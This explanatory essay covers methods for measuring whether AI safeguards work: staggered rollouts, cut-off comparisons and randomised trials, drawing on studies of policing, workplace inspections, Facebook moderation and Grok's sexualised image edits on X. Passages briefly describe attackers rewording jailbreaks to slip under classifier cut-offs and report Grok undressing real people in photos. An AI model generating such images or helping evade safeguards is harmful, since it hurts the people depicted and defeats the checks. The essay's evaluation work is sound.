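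Announcements can also affect behaviour by revealing information. After the Fed raised rates by more than expected, professional forecasters predicted faster growth, although higher rates should slow the economy. Nakamura and Steinsson argue that forecasters took the rise as a sign that the Fed was optimistic. Similarly, a developer that announces a fix for a jailbreak tells attackers that the jailbreak exists, and some may try it on other products. That would raise incidents there and make the fix look better than it was when compared with those products.

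A surprising change can still be a response to risk. On 10 September 2001, a one-month interest rate that tracks expectations of Fed policy was 3.41%, close to the Fed's target of 3.5%, so traders weren't expecting a large cut. A week later, after the terrorist attacks, the Fed cut its target to 3% before the markets reopened. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that standard statistical models treat this cut as unrelated to the economy's prospects, because their variables don't capture the attacks.

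An emergency patch for a new jailbreak has the same problem. Users don't expect it, but the developer releases it because the risk has risen. Market prices already reflect the predictable part of the Fed's behaviour before the window opens. AI incident logs have no equivalent, so the analyst has to find out why the developer released the patch when it did.

### Staggered rollouts

Companies often add a safeguard to one product or country at a time. The products or countries without the safeguard can then serve as a comparison for those that already have it. Suppose two products each have 40 incidents per million sessions and their underlying risk stays constant. A new safeguard prevents 4 of those 40 incidents in its first month and 10 from its second month on.

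| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, safeguard from month 2 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Product B, safeguard from month 3 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

From month 1 to month 2, incidents fall by 4 in product A and stay level in product B, so the estimated effect of the safeguard is −4, which is correct. From month 2 to month 3, product B gets the safeguard and its incidents also fall by 4, but product A's incidents fall by 6 because its safeguard is becoming more effective. Using product A as the comparison gives −4 − (−6) = +2, so the safeguard seems to cause harm.

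The usual regression, with a constant for each product and each month, averages the two comparisons and gives −1. The safeguard's true effects in the table are −4, −10 and −4, which average −6. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the regression's estimate is always a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups and two periods, including those that use already-treated groups as controls. The estimate can be interpreted causally only if parallel trends holds and the effect stays constant over time. If the effect grows, the regression understates it and can get its sign wrong.

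One remedy is to compare each product only with products that don't have the safeguard yet. In this example, that leaves only the −4 from month 2. The analyst can't see the effect grow to −10, because both products have the safeguard by month 3. A third product that never gets the safeguard would solve this problem. According to Goodman-Bacon's guide, event studies are especially trustworthy when the untreated group is large.

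Choosing comparisons carefully doesn't help if the developer rolls out the safeguard in response to risk. If it protects the product under attack first, and the others as attackers reach them, the thermostat effect returns.

### Police after terrorist attacks

After a terrorist attack, governments can deploy police for reasons that have little to do with ordinary crime. Attacks are therefore useful for studying the effect of police on crime, which elections were too weak an instrument to measure. On 18 July 1994, a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later, the Argentine government posted police around the clock at more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions.

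*Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) compared car thefts on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods from April to December 1994, leaving out the two weeks after the attack. The 37 blocks with protected institutions had 0.081 fewer thefts a month than if they had followed the trend on blocks more than two blocks from any protected building. This is a reduction of about 75% relative to the more distant blocks' average of 0.108 thefts a month after the attack. Thefts one or two blocks from the guards did not change significantly.

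The timing supported a causal interpretation. Di Tella and Schargrodsky tried every possible week in the data as the start of protection, and the model fitted best with the last week of July, when police actually arrived. When they pretended that the attack had happened at the end of April, May or June, they found no significant effect.

Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examine the same data in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* and accept that the government didn't choose the blocks because of car theft. They object that the protection may have increased thefts on the comparison blocks, which would make the guards seem to prevent more crime than they did. Thieves may have moved around the corner, and some of the guards came from local police stations, which could have left other streets with fewer patrols. The government also banned parking outside protected buildings, so some of the cars may have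 moved too.

To check this, Donohue and colleagues separated blocks near an institution (within three blocks) from more distant ones. They then matched blocks in the same neighbourhood that had identical numbers of thefts in each month before the attack. Relative to the distant blocks, monthly thefts rose by 0.061 on the nearby blocks and fell by only 0.014 on the protected blocks, a drop that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the guards moved crime instead of preventing it.

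The re-examination still leaves open the possibility that guards reduce car theft. Matching left only 21 protected blocks, and 15 of those had no car thefts in the months before the attack, so the guards there had little to prevent. In Belgrano, the neighbourhood with the most theft, the matched estimate was −0.087, about the same as the original result but very imprecise. Donohue and colleagues conclude that the data don't support firm inferences.

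The London bombings of 7 July 2005 allowed a better test, because researchers could measure both police presence and crime. For about six weeks after four bombs exploded on the city's public transport, the police concentrated officers in five central boroughs. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008) compared those boroughs with the rest of London, using changes from the same weeks of the previous year to remove seasonal patterns. Relative to the other boroughs, police hours per resident rose by 34.6% and crime fell by 11.1%. The paper's preferred estimate is that 10% more police activity reduces crime by about 3.2%.

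Ordinary regressions on the same data showed the thermostat pattern. Boroughs with more police had more crime, but year-on-year changes in police and crime were almost unrelated, because police hours normally changed little. The bombings provided the independent variation that those regressions lacked.

The London study also avoids one of the problems in Buenos Aires, because its comparison area didn't lose protection. Officers worked so much overtime that police hours in the outer boroughs hardly changed. Draca and colleagues found no strong evidence that crime moved to other boroughs, although they couldn't test for movement within a borough.

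The drop in crime largely coincided with the six weeks of extra policing. An attack can also reduce crime by, for instance, keeping tourists at home or making commuters more watchful, but such caution would more likely fade gradually. When Draca and colleagues tested every week of the year separately, they found no other run of six weeks with significant falls. Theft, robbery and violence fell, while burglary and vandalism, which officers on busy streets are less likely to prevent, did not.

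The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Allowing each borough its own trend roughly halved the estimated fall in crime, though it remained statistically significant. *Panic on the streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2011), the later journal version, estimates that crime falls by 3% to 4% for each 10% increase in police.

### Restrictions on Grok's image editing

The closest AI example with dated counts of harmful output involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the surge began on 31 December, after Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, and X first restricted the feature on 8 January.

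*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X first limited image editing to paying users. X later blocked Grok's editing of photographs to show real people in revealing clothes worldwide, and its generation of new images of that kind in places where they are illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates a further restriction on X to 14 January.

Several groups counted the images. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives figures from before and after the first restriction. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a researcher's one-day count, and The Decoder reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) measures what remained in February and March.

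| Period | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | About half of images |
| 24 hours in early January | Bloomberg | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |
| 11 days | CCDH, in The Decoder | Sexualised images | 65% of images, or about 3 million |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | Below 10% of images |
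| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Conversations where Grok sexualised a real person without consent | About 3% of conversations with a generated image |

The sources use different definitions, so these figures don't form a single series. If someone asks for a picture of themselves in a swimsuit, it might count as minimal clothing, but Fontana and colleagues would exclude it. The fall from below 10% in January to about 3% by March is therefore weak evidence of whether the safeguards improved. Only the two AI Forensics figures are close to a before-and-after comparison.

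Even that comparison can't isolate the effect of the restrictions. AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13 and 14 January, too early to capture much of the effect of the restriction that began on the 14th. The earlier rule limited editing to paying users, which should reduce the number of images but not necessarily the share that are sexualised. That share may have fallen because paying users asked for such images less often, because X had already begun to block some requests, or because the craze was fading. AI Forensics thinks the drop suggests that X had added safeguards. Given the size of the drop, that is probably right, but two measurements can't show how much of it the safeguards caused.

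X also chose the dates in response to the harm. Authorities in several countries had opened investigations before it extended the restrictions, so this is the incident-following rule. But the harm may not explain the exact hour of each change. If the hour depended on when engineers finished their work, comparing hourly counts before and after the change could still give a good estimate of its immediate effect. X has the records to do this. An outside researcher would need the time of each change and enough images from each hour, all judged by the same standard.

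Such an estimate would apply only to X. AI Forensics reports that Grok's own app and website could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. The restrictions on X didn't cover the app, but using it as a comparison group could exaggerate their benefit, because users blocked on X might switch to the app and raise its output. Thieves who moved around the corner in Buenos Aires created the same problem. The total across X, the app and the website would better measure the harm prevented.

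### Dates that governments chose

Governments set the timing of three other changes to AI safeguards in 2026 and early 2027. A government is less likely than a developer to choose a date in response to the developer's latest incident figures, but it can still choose one in response to the level of risk.

| Change | Who chose the date | Time to prepare | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | US government, after a report of a jailbreak | Little or none | All use of the models stopped, and Fable 5 came back with a new classifier |
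| EU ban on nudification apps, 2 December 2026 | EU legislators | At least four months | Victims gained a new reason to complain |
| New York's RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | State legislators | Months | Companies must report serious incidents, and a similar Illinois law starts at the same time |

The first change, the export controls that took Fable 5 offline, was the most sudden. The controls also covered Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government acted because it thought the models were dangerous. But if the reported jailbreak added little real risk, as Anthropic's tests suggested, the date of the controls had little to do with any change in R.

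The larger difficulty is that the withdrawal removed the models, not just a safeguard. Fable 5's incidents had to fall to zero along with its use, so the drop gives no information about its classifiers. Comparing the model's last days before the withdrawal with its first days back would at least compare the old classifier with the new one. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, only three days before the withdrawal. A new model's first users are also probably unusual, and the publicity could have attracted attackers by July.

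An analyst could count AI-assisted cyberattacks across all companies to test whether withdrawing a leading model reduces attacks. If attackers switched to other models, the total would hardly change. With 19 days of data, the analyst could probably detect only a large drop.

The EU ban's start date is better suited to this kind of design. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment containing the ban took effect on 27 July, and the ban applies from 2 December. Legislators may have acted because the problem was growing, but they couldn't have known how many people would use these apps in the first week of December. An analyst could compare visits to the apps from EU countries with visits from similar countries outside the EU.

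Companies had time to act early, so a comparison of November with December might find little change even if the ban worked. The baseline should come from before July, or earlier if companies began preparing while legislators were negotiating. Some companies may also have removed the feature worldwide, which would reduce use in the comparison countries and hide part of the benefit. Users who disguise their location would make the benefit look larger than it is, because their visits would seem to move out of the EU.

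Complaints from victims would be a poor measure, since a ban encourages people to report images they would previously have ignored. Activity on the sites where people make these images is less affected by changes in reporting. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that a new US regulation had not suppressed activity on three such forums. These forums probably attract the most determined users, so the result may not apply to people who would use an ordinary app if it were legal.

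The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Legislators chose the start date well, because the start of the year has no obvious connection to the risk that week. But the law changes what gets recorded on the same day that it may change behaviour. This is a serious measurement problem, because recorded incidents could rise even if harm falls.

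New York's law may also change safeguards only slightly. California has required published frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, so many of the companies will already have adapted. They tend to run the same models across the country, which rules out comparing New York with other states. Outsiders could avoid the reporting problem by running regular tests, such as measuring the share of known jailbreaks that still work on each company's models. But these tests would measure the strength of the safeguards rather than the harm they prevent.

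Developers could make release dates more useful for evaluation by setting them in advance. For example, a company could release finished safeguards on the first Tuesday of each month, regardless of the latest incident figures, and leave its other safeguards unchanged for the following week. Urgent fixes would still go out immediately, and the analyst would exclude them, much as Romer and Romer excluded interest rate changes that the Fed made between meetings. The drawback is that some users would wait up to a month for safeguards that were already finished.

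## Cut-offs and random assignment

A fixed release date is useful because the risk just before it is about the same as the risk just after it. A cut-off allows a similar comparison between cases that arrive on the same day. Many safeguards switch on at a particular score or age. If a classifier intervenes at 0.8, a request that scores 0.801 gets the safeguard and one that scores 0.799 doesn't, although the two are almost equally risky. A study that compares cases just above and just below a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design.

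### Comparing cases on either side of a line

Underlying risk usually rises smoothly with the score, but the safeguard's strength jumps at the line. Any jump in incidents at the same point should therefore come from the safeguard:

jump in Y = −b × jump in S

In the earlier classifier example, protection cut harm among flagged requests by 95%, but those requests still looked ten times as harmful as the rest. Suppose requests near the cut-off would lead to harm 4 times in 1,000 without protection. The analyst would see a rate of 4 per 1,000 just below the cut-off and 0.2 per 1,000 just above it, so the comparison would give the true reduction of 95%.

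This design also deals with regression to the mean. If a company tightens the safeguards on every product with eight or more incidents in a month, products with seven will tend to improve by luck almost as much as products with eight, so comparing the two groups is still nearly fair.

Very few cases fall exactly at the cut-off, so analysts fit a separate trend on each side, give more weight to the nearest cases, and measure the gap between the two trends at the cut-off. Including cases from further away makes the estimate more precise, but those cases are less alike.

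Sometimes the cut-off changes only the chance of getting the safeguard. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025) calls this design "fuzzy", as opposed to a "sharp" one in which everybody follows the rule. In a fuzzy design, the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of cases treated. The result applies only to "compliers", the cases whose treatment depended on which side of the cut-off they fell on.

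### Automated moderation on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used a fuzzy design to study a classifier that scores Facebook comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, and deletes comments and warns their authors above a higher one. The design is fuzzy because users can report comments that score below a threshold, and other systems can exempt comments that score above it.

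The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million adult users in the United States between June and August 2022. For each thread and each user, the researchers found the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold. They then counted the later comments and the times Facebook hid or deleted one. The table shows the effect of deletion on the second count.

| Group | Follow-up | Change in later interventions (95% confidence interval) | Average just below the line |
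|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with 20 or fewer comments | Rest of the thread | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 1.5 |
| First-time offenders | 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.23 |
| First-time offenders | 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | Not given |
| Repeat offenders | 28 days | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | Not given |

In short threads, the drop was almost as large (−0.88) when the researchers excluded the person whose comment Facebook had deleted, so other people in the thread also broke fewer rules. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads. Hiding a comment had no statistically significant effect on anyone, although the samples for hiding were several times larger.

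Some of the improvement came from people posting less. In the first week, first-time offenders posted about 4.6 fewer comments because of deletion, compared with an average of 13 among those just below the cut-off. Interventions fell by half, but interventions per comment fell by only about a quarter. After 28 days, the effect on posting was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the effect on rule-breaking remained. Deletion therefore seems to have changed how people behaved as well as how much they wrote.

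The researchers repeated the analysis on behaviour from before each deletion and found no jumps, as expected if users on the two sides of a threshold were alike. They also found no sign that comments bunched just below a threshold, which would have suggested that users were adjusting their scores.

The results measure only part of what moderation achieves. Facebook had already hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, so the comparison shows the benefit of deleting a comment over hiding it. The comparison also leaves out the harm that Facebook prevented by removing the comment itself.

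### Limits of cut-off comparisons

The estimate holds only near the cut-off. In the classifier example, protection prevents 3.8 harmful outcomes per 1,000 requests at the cut-off but 19 per 1,000 among all flagged requests, because most of the danger comes from requests well above the cut-off. Applying the first number to every flagged request would understate the benefit by a factor of five.

For some decisions, though, the effect near the line is the one that matters. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) interprets it as the effect of moving the threshold slightly, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79. The paper also describes a complication with returning users. Someone the classifier blocks today may write differently tomorrow and get a different score, so a single comparison at the line doesn't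 capture the effect of applying the threshold repeatedly.

A more serious problem arises if users can adjust their scores. Suppose 10,000 requests fall just above a line and 10,000 just below it, with 40 harmful ones on each side, and the safeguard does nothing. If attackers reword 20 of the harmful requests above the line so that they score below it, the analyst will count 60 harmful outcomes below the line and 20 above, and the safeguard will seem to have cut harm by two thirds. Few Facebook users could have known their scores, but people who write jailbreaks test one wording after another. Developers might also be tempted to rerun a model's hazard tests until it scores just under a capability threshold.

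Age limits look like a safer case because people can't change their date of birth. In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) studied a law that since December 2025 has required ten social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. They surveyed adolescents before the law took effect and about three months afterwards, then compared those just under 16 with those just over. The estimated difference in daily use at the cut-off was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83 points.

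An interval that wide rules out almost nothing. The study recruited 436 adolescents, but only 49 below the cut-off and 38 above it were close enough to it to be included in that analysis. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a gap of 45 points, far more than a weakly enforced law was likely to produce. More than 85% of the under-16s still used the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

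Other evidence suggests that the law had some effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of about 17 percentage points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reports that the Australian regulator's evaluation also found a modest fall in the number of under-16s with accounts.

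Comparing people on either side of sixteen is also awkward, because at that age Australians in most states can legally consent to sex, start learning to drive and leave school. Any of these could change how much time they spend online. Barnes and colleagues also found that families on the two sides of the cut-off differed in socioeconomic status.

ChatGPT uses a score to decide which users get age restrictions. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether each user is under 18 from signals such as stated age, the age of the account and the times of day when the person is active. Users whom the model places under 18, or whose age is uncertain, get extra protection from sensitive content. Adults can remove the restrictions by taking a selfie.

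An analyst with OpenAI's data could compare accounts just above and just below the model's cut-off. The selfie check would make the design fuzzy but still usable if the analyst grouped accounts by their original scores. Grouping them by final status would mix in differences between people who verify their age and people who don't. The comparison would fail if teenagers learned which signals make an account look older. OpenAI does not appear to have published such an evaluation.

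A cut-off comparison also can't detect changes in behaviour that the cut-off causes on both sides. If users learn that a chatbot has become stricter, they may all phrase their requests more carefully. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) proposes randomising the cut-off between a low and a high value. A developer could randomly assign countries a cut-off of 0.7 or 0.8 and compare total harm between the two groups. That comparison would include the effect on people far from either cut-off.

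### Adding independent variation on purpose

With random assignment, the developer deliberately adds variation to S that is unrelated to R, so it doesn't need a cut-off. The other designs have to find such variation by luck. The developer can still give riskier products more protection. For instance, it could keep the companion app at 6 units of safeguard and the writing assistant at 1, then give a random half of each product's users one more unit. Within each product, the two halves face the same underlying risk apart from chance, so the difference in their incidents is the effect of the extra unit.

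This works even if the developer keeps responding to incidents. Suppose b is 10 and the developer follows the incident rule separately in each half, with k = 0.1. As incidents fall in the half with the extra unit, the rule removes half of that unit. The two halves end up differing by 0.5 units and 5 incidents per million sessions, and dividing 5 by 0.5 gives the correct b of 10. A fuzzy cut-off design uses the same division. The analyst has to compare the halves that the lottery created, not the users who ended up with strong and weak safeguards.

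### Random inspections of workplaces

Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) said that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The benefit lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

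Levine contrasted this with inspections that follow accidents or complaints, which are subject to two biases that random selection removes. Many of those workplaces have continuing safety problems, which makes inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after a spike even without an inspection (regression to the mean), which makes inspections look better than they are.

Random assignment doesn't remove errors in recording. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller injury logs, and large manufacturing plants reported more than twice as many injuries after regulators fined a few of them for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. The researchers therefore counted workers' compensation claims, because inspections give firms no new reason to record those.

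The study falls short of a true randomised trial. The US Department of Labor reviewed it and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they had to choose the comparison firms by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited.

A later study used a complete lottery among 13,251 of the most dangerous workplaces in a federal programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, the workplaces OSHA selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years (p = 0.07). OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, so an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4%. That estimate is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected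 24% of the unselected workplaces within the next three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a larger effect from OSHA's randomised inspections, with 9% fewer serious injuries over five years.

Under the same federal programme, OSHA gave priority to workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a cut-off. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, found that inspections reduced cases involving time off work, restricted duties or a transfer, but only in the following calendar year. They found no effect on other kinds of cases. According to a conference summary, crossing the cut-off raised the share of workplaces inspected by 22.7 percentage points, and their 2017 working paper estimates that an inspection led to 1.6 fewer cases per 100 full-time workers. Together these figures imply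 a drop of only about 0.36 cases per 100 at the cut-off. Employers reported the injury counts, so better record-keeping after inspections could have hidden part of the benefit.

Johnson and colleagues also used the lottery to estimate where inspections prevent the most injuries. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected inspections to prevent the most, and nearly as many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. Inspecting high-risk workplaces was therefore a good policy, but it makes ordinary injury records misleading, so OSHA needed some random inspections to measure how well the policy worked.

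### Trials that keep basic protection in place

An AI developer can run a trial without leaving anyone unprotected, by giving everyone its usual safeguards and randomising who gets an additional measure.

| What the developer randomises | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order of rollout | Lots decide which of 20 countries get a finished filter each week | The comparison ends once every country has the filter, so it can miss slow effects |
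| Strength of an added layer | Everyone on the companion app keeps 6 units, and a random half get a seventh | The result says little about the value of the first six |
| Periods with and without an added layer | A coin toss each morning decides whether the layer is on that day | Effects can carry over from one day to the next |

Randomising the rollout order avoids the main danger of other staggered rollouts, where the developer may protect the product under attack first. Alternating periods are useful when blocked attackers might move to accounts in the comparison group, because the layer is switched on or off for everyone at once and, when it is on, it covers every account. Randomising whole countries also helps, but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

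Some people object to withholding a safeguard even briefly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons for not randomising moderation: exempting some users would leave up content that may hurt other people, and malicious users could exploit the exemption. The people hurt may also never have agreed to be in an experiment.

One reply is that nobody knows beforehand whether a new safeguard will help. If it causes harm, the group without it is better off. Another is that somebody often has to wait anyway. OSHA can't inspect every dangerous workplace in a year, and a developer may have too few reviewers to check every suspicious account. A lottery then changes only who waits. The developer can make exploitation harder by keeping the assignments secret and basing them on something attackers can't easily change. Assigning by account would be easy to exploit, because a person who can open fifty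 accounts will soon find an exempt one.

These replies are convincing for a new filter of uncertain value, but weak when the developer already has good evidence that a safeguard prevents severe harm. For example, no company should switch off its bioweapons classifiers for a random half of the public to measure their effect.

The developer can also run a trial that adds protection instead of removing it. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) says that, with teenagers who have never used social media, researchers running a real trial would encourage some to stay off it rather than encourage others to join. The paper also warns that quitting after years of use may have a different effect from never starting. Similarly, switching off a filter for a week won't show how people would behave in a product that never had one.

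### How many incidents a trial needs

Rare harms require very large trials. Suppose a developer assigns the same number of sessions to two groups and wants an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halves incidents, using the usual 5% significance level. Random counts have a convenient property: the square root of a count varies by about 1/2, whether the count is large or small. The difference between two such square roots therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To meet both requirements, the expected difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large:

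√(incidents without the safeguard) − √(incidents with it) = 2.8 × 0.71 ≈ 2

With 46 expected incidents in one group and 23 in the other, the difference between the square roots is 6.78 − 4.80, or about 2. If the harm occurs once per million sessions without the safeguard, each group needs 46 million sessions.

| Reduction to detect | Expected incidents without the safeguard | Expected incidents with it | Sessions per group, at one incident per million |
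|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 4 | 16 million |
| 50% | 46 | 23 | 46 million |
| 25% | 219 | 164 | 219 million |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,341 | 1.5 billion |

The companion app has a much higher incident rate. A seventh unit of safeguard would lower it from 40 to 30 per million sessions, so the trial would need about 5.5 million sessions per group.

Whether a trial is feasible depends mostly on the size of the company. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Even if each user had only one session a week, ChatGPT would reach the 92 million sessions needed across both groups in less than a day. A company with a million sessions a week would need almost two years. At one session per user per week, ChatGPT would also need almost two years if the harm occurred once in a billion sessions.

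These numbers are minimums because they assume independent incidents. If each attacker causes five incidents, the trial needs about 46 attackers in the unprotected group, or 230 incidents. Imperfect compliance also increases the sample size needed. In the OSHA lottery, selection raised the share of workplaces inspected by roughly 56 percentage points (80% minus 24%). With that difference, a trial needs about three times as many workplaces as it would with full compliance.

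### Counting near misses instead

A developer can make a trial smaller by counting events that are more common than harm, such as blocked attempts, near misses or unsafe replies. If near misses are 50 times as frequent as harmful incidents and the safeguard halves both, the trial needs only a fiftieth as many sessions.

But the safeguard might reduce near misses without reducing harm. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 near misses come from curious users who would never act on an answer, and 10 come from people who would. A filter that stops all the curious users and none of the others cuts near misses by 99% and prevents no harm. Counting attempts has a further problem, because blocking can increase them, as it did in the simulated bank that Yu and colleagues studied.

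The Australian study also used a substitute outcome. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence*, the psychiatrist Dennis Ougrin points out that the study measured social media use, not mental health, self-harm or education. Even a precise estimate of the law's effect on use would not have shown whether it made adolescents safer.

The developer has to record its chosen outcome the same way in both groups. One way to do this is to run the same monitor on both groups but let it block actions only in the treatment group. The developer then has to decide beforehand which events are serious enough for staff to step in, in either group, and count those events as incidents in both.

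Few published studies from 2025 or 2026 test safeguards on people using AI in their daily lives, and those that do tend to be small. *Safety Nudges* (2026) followed 45 chatbot users who had a tool that warned them about overconfident, flattering or manipulative replies. The study looked at their awareness of risks and how they used chatbots, but 45 people are far too few to measure rare harms.

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger randomised experiment in *Taming toxic talk*, although the AI was the safeguard rather than the source of the harm. They recruited 893 Reddit users who had recently posted toxic comments and assigned them to one of five kinds of chatbot conversation or to a control group. People in the control group had also agreed to take part, so willingness to talk couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

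In the month after the conversations, none of the chatbots significantly reduced toxic behaviour compared with the control group, though with 893 people divided among six groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Anyone who had judged the chatbots by the conversations alone would probably have called them a success, because about 21% of participants reflected on their own behaviour, and 38% did with one type of chatbot.
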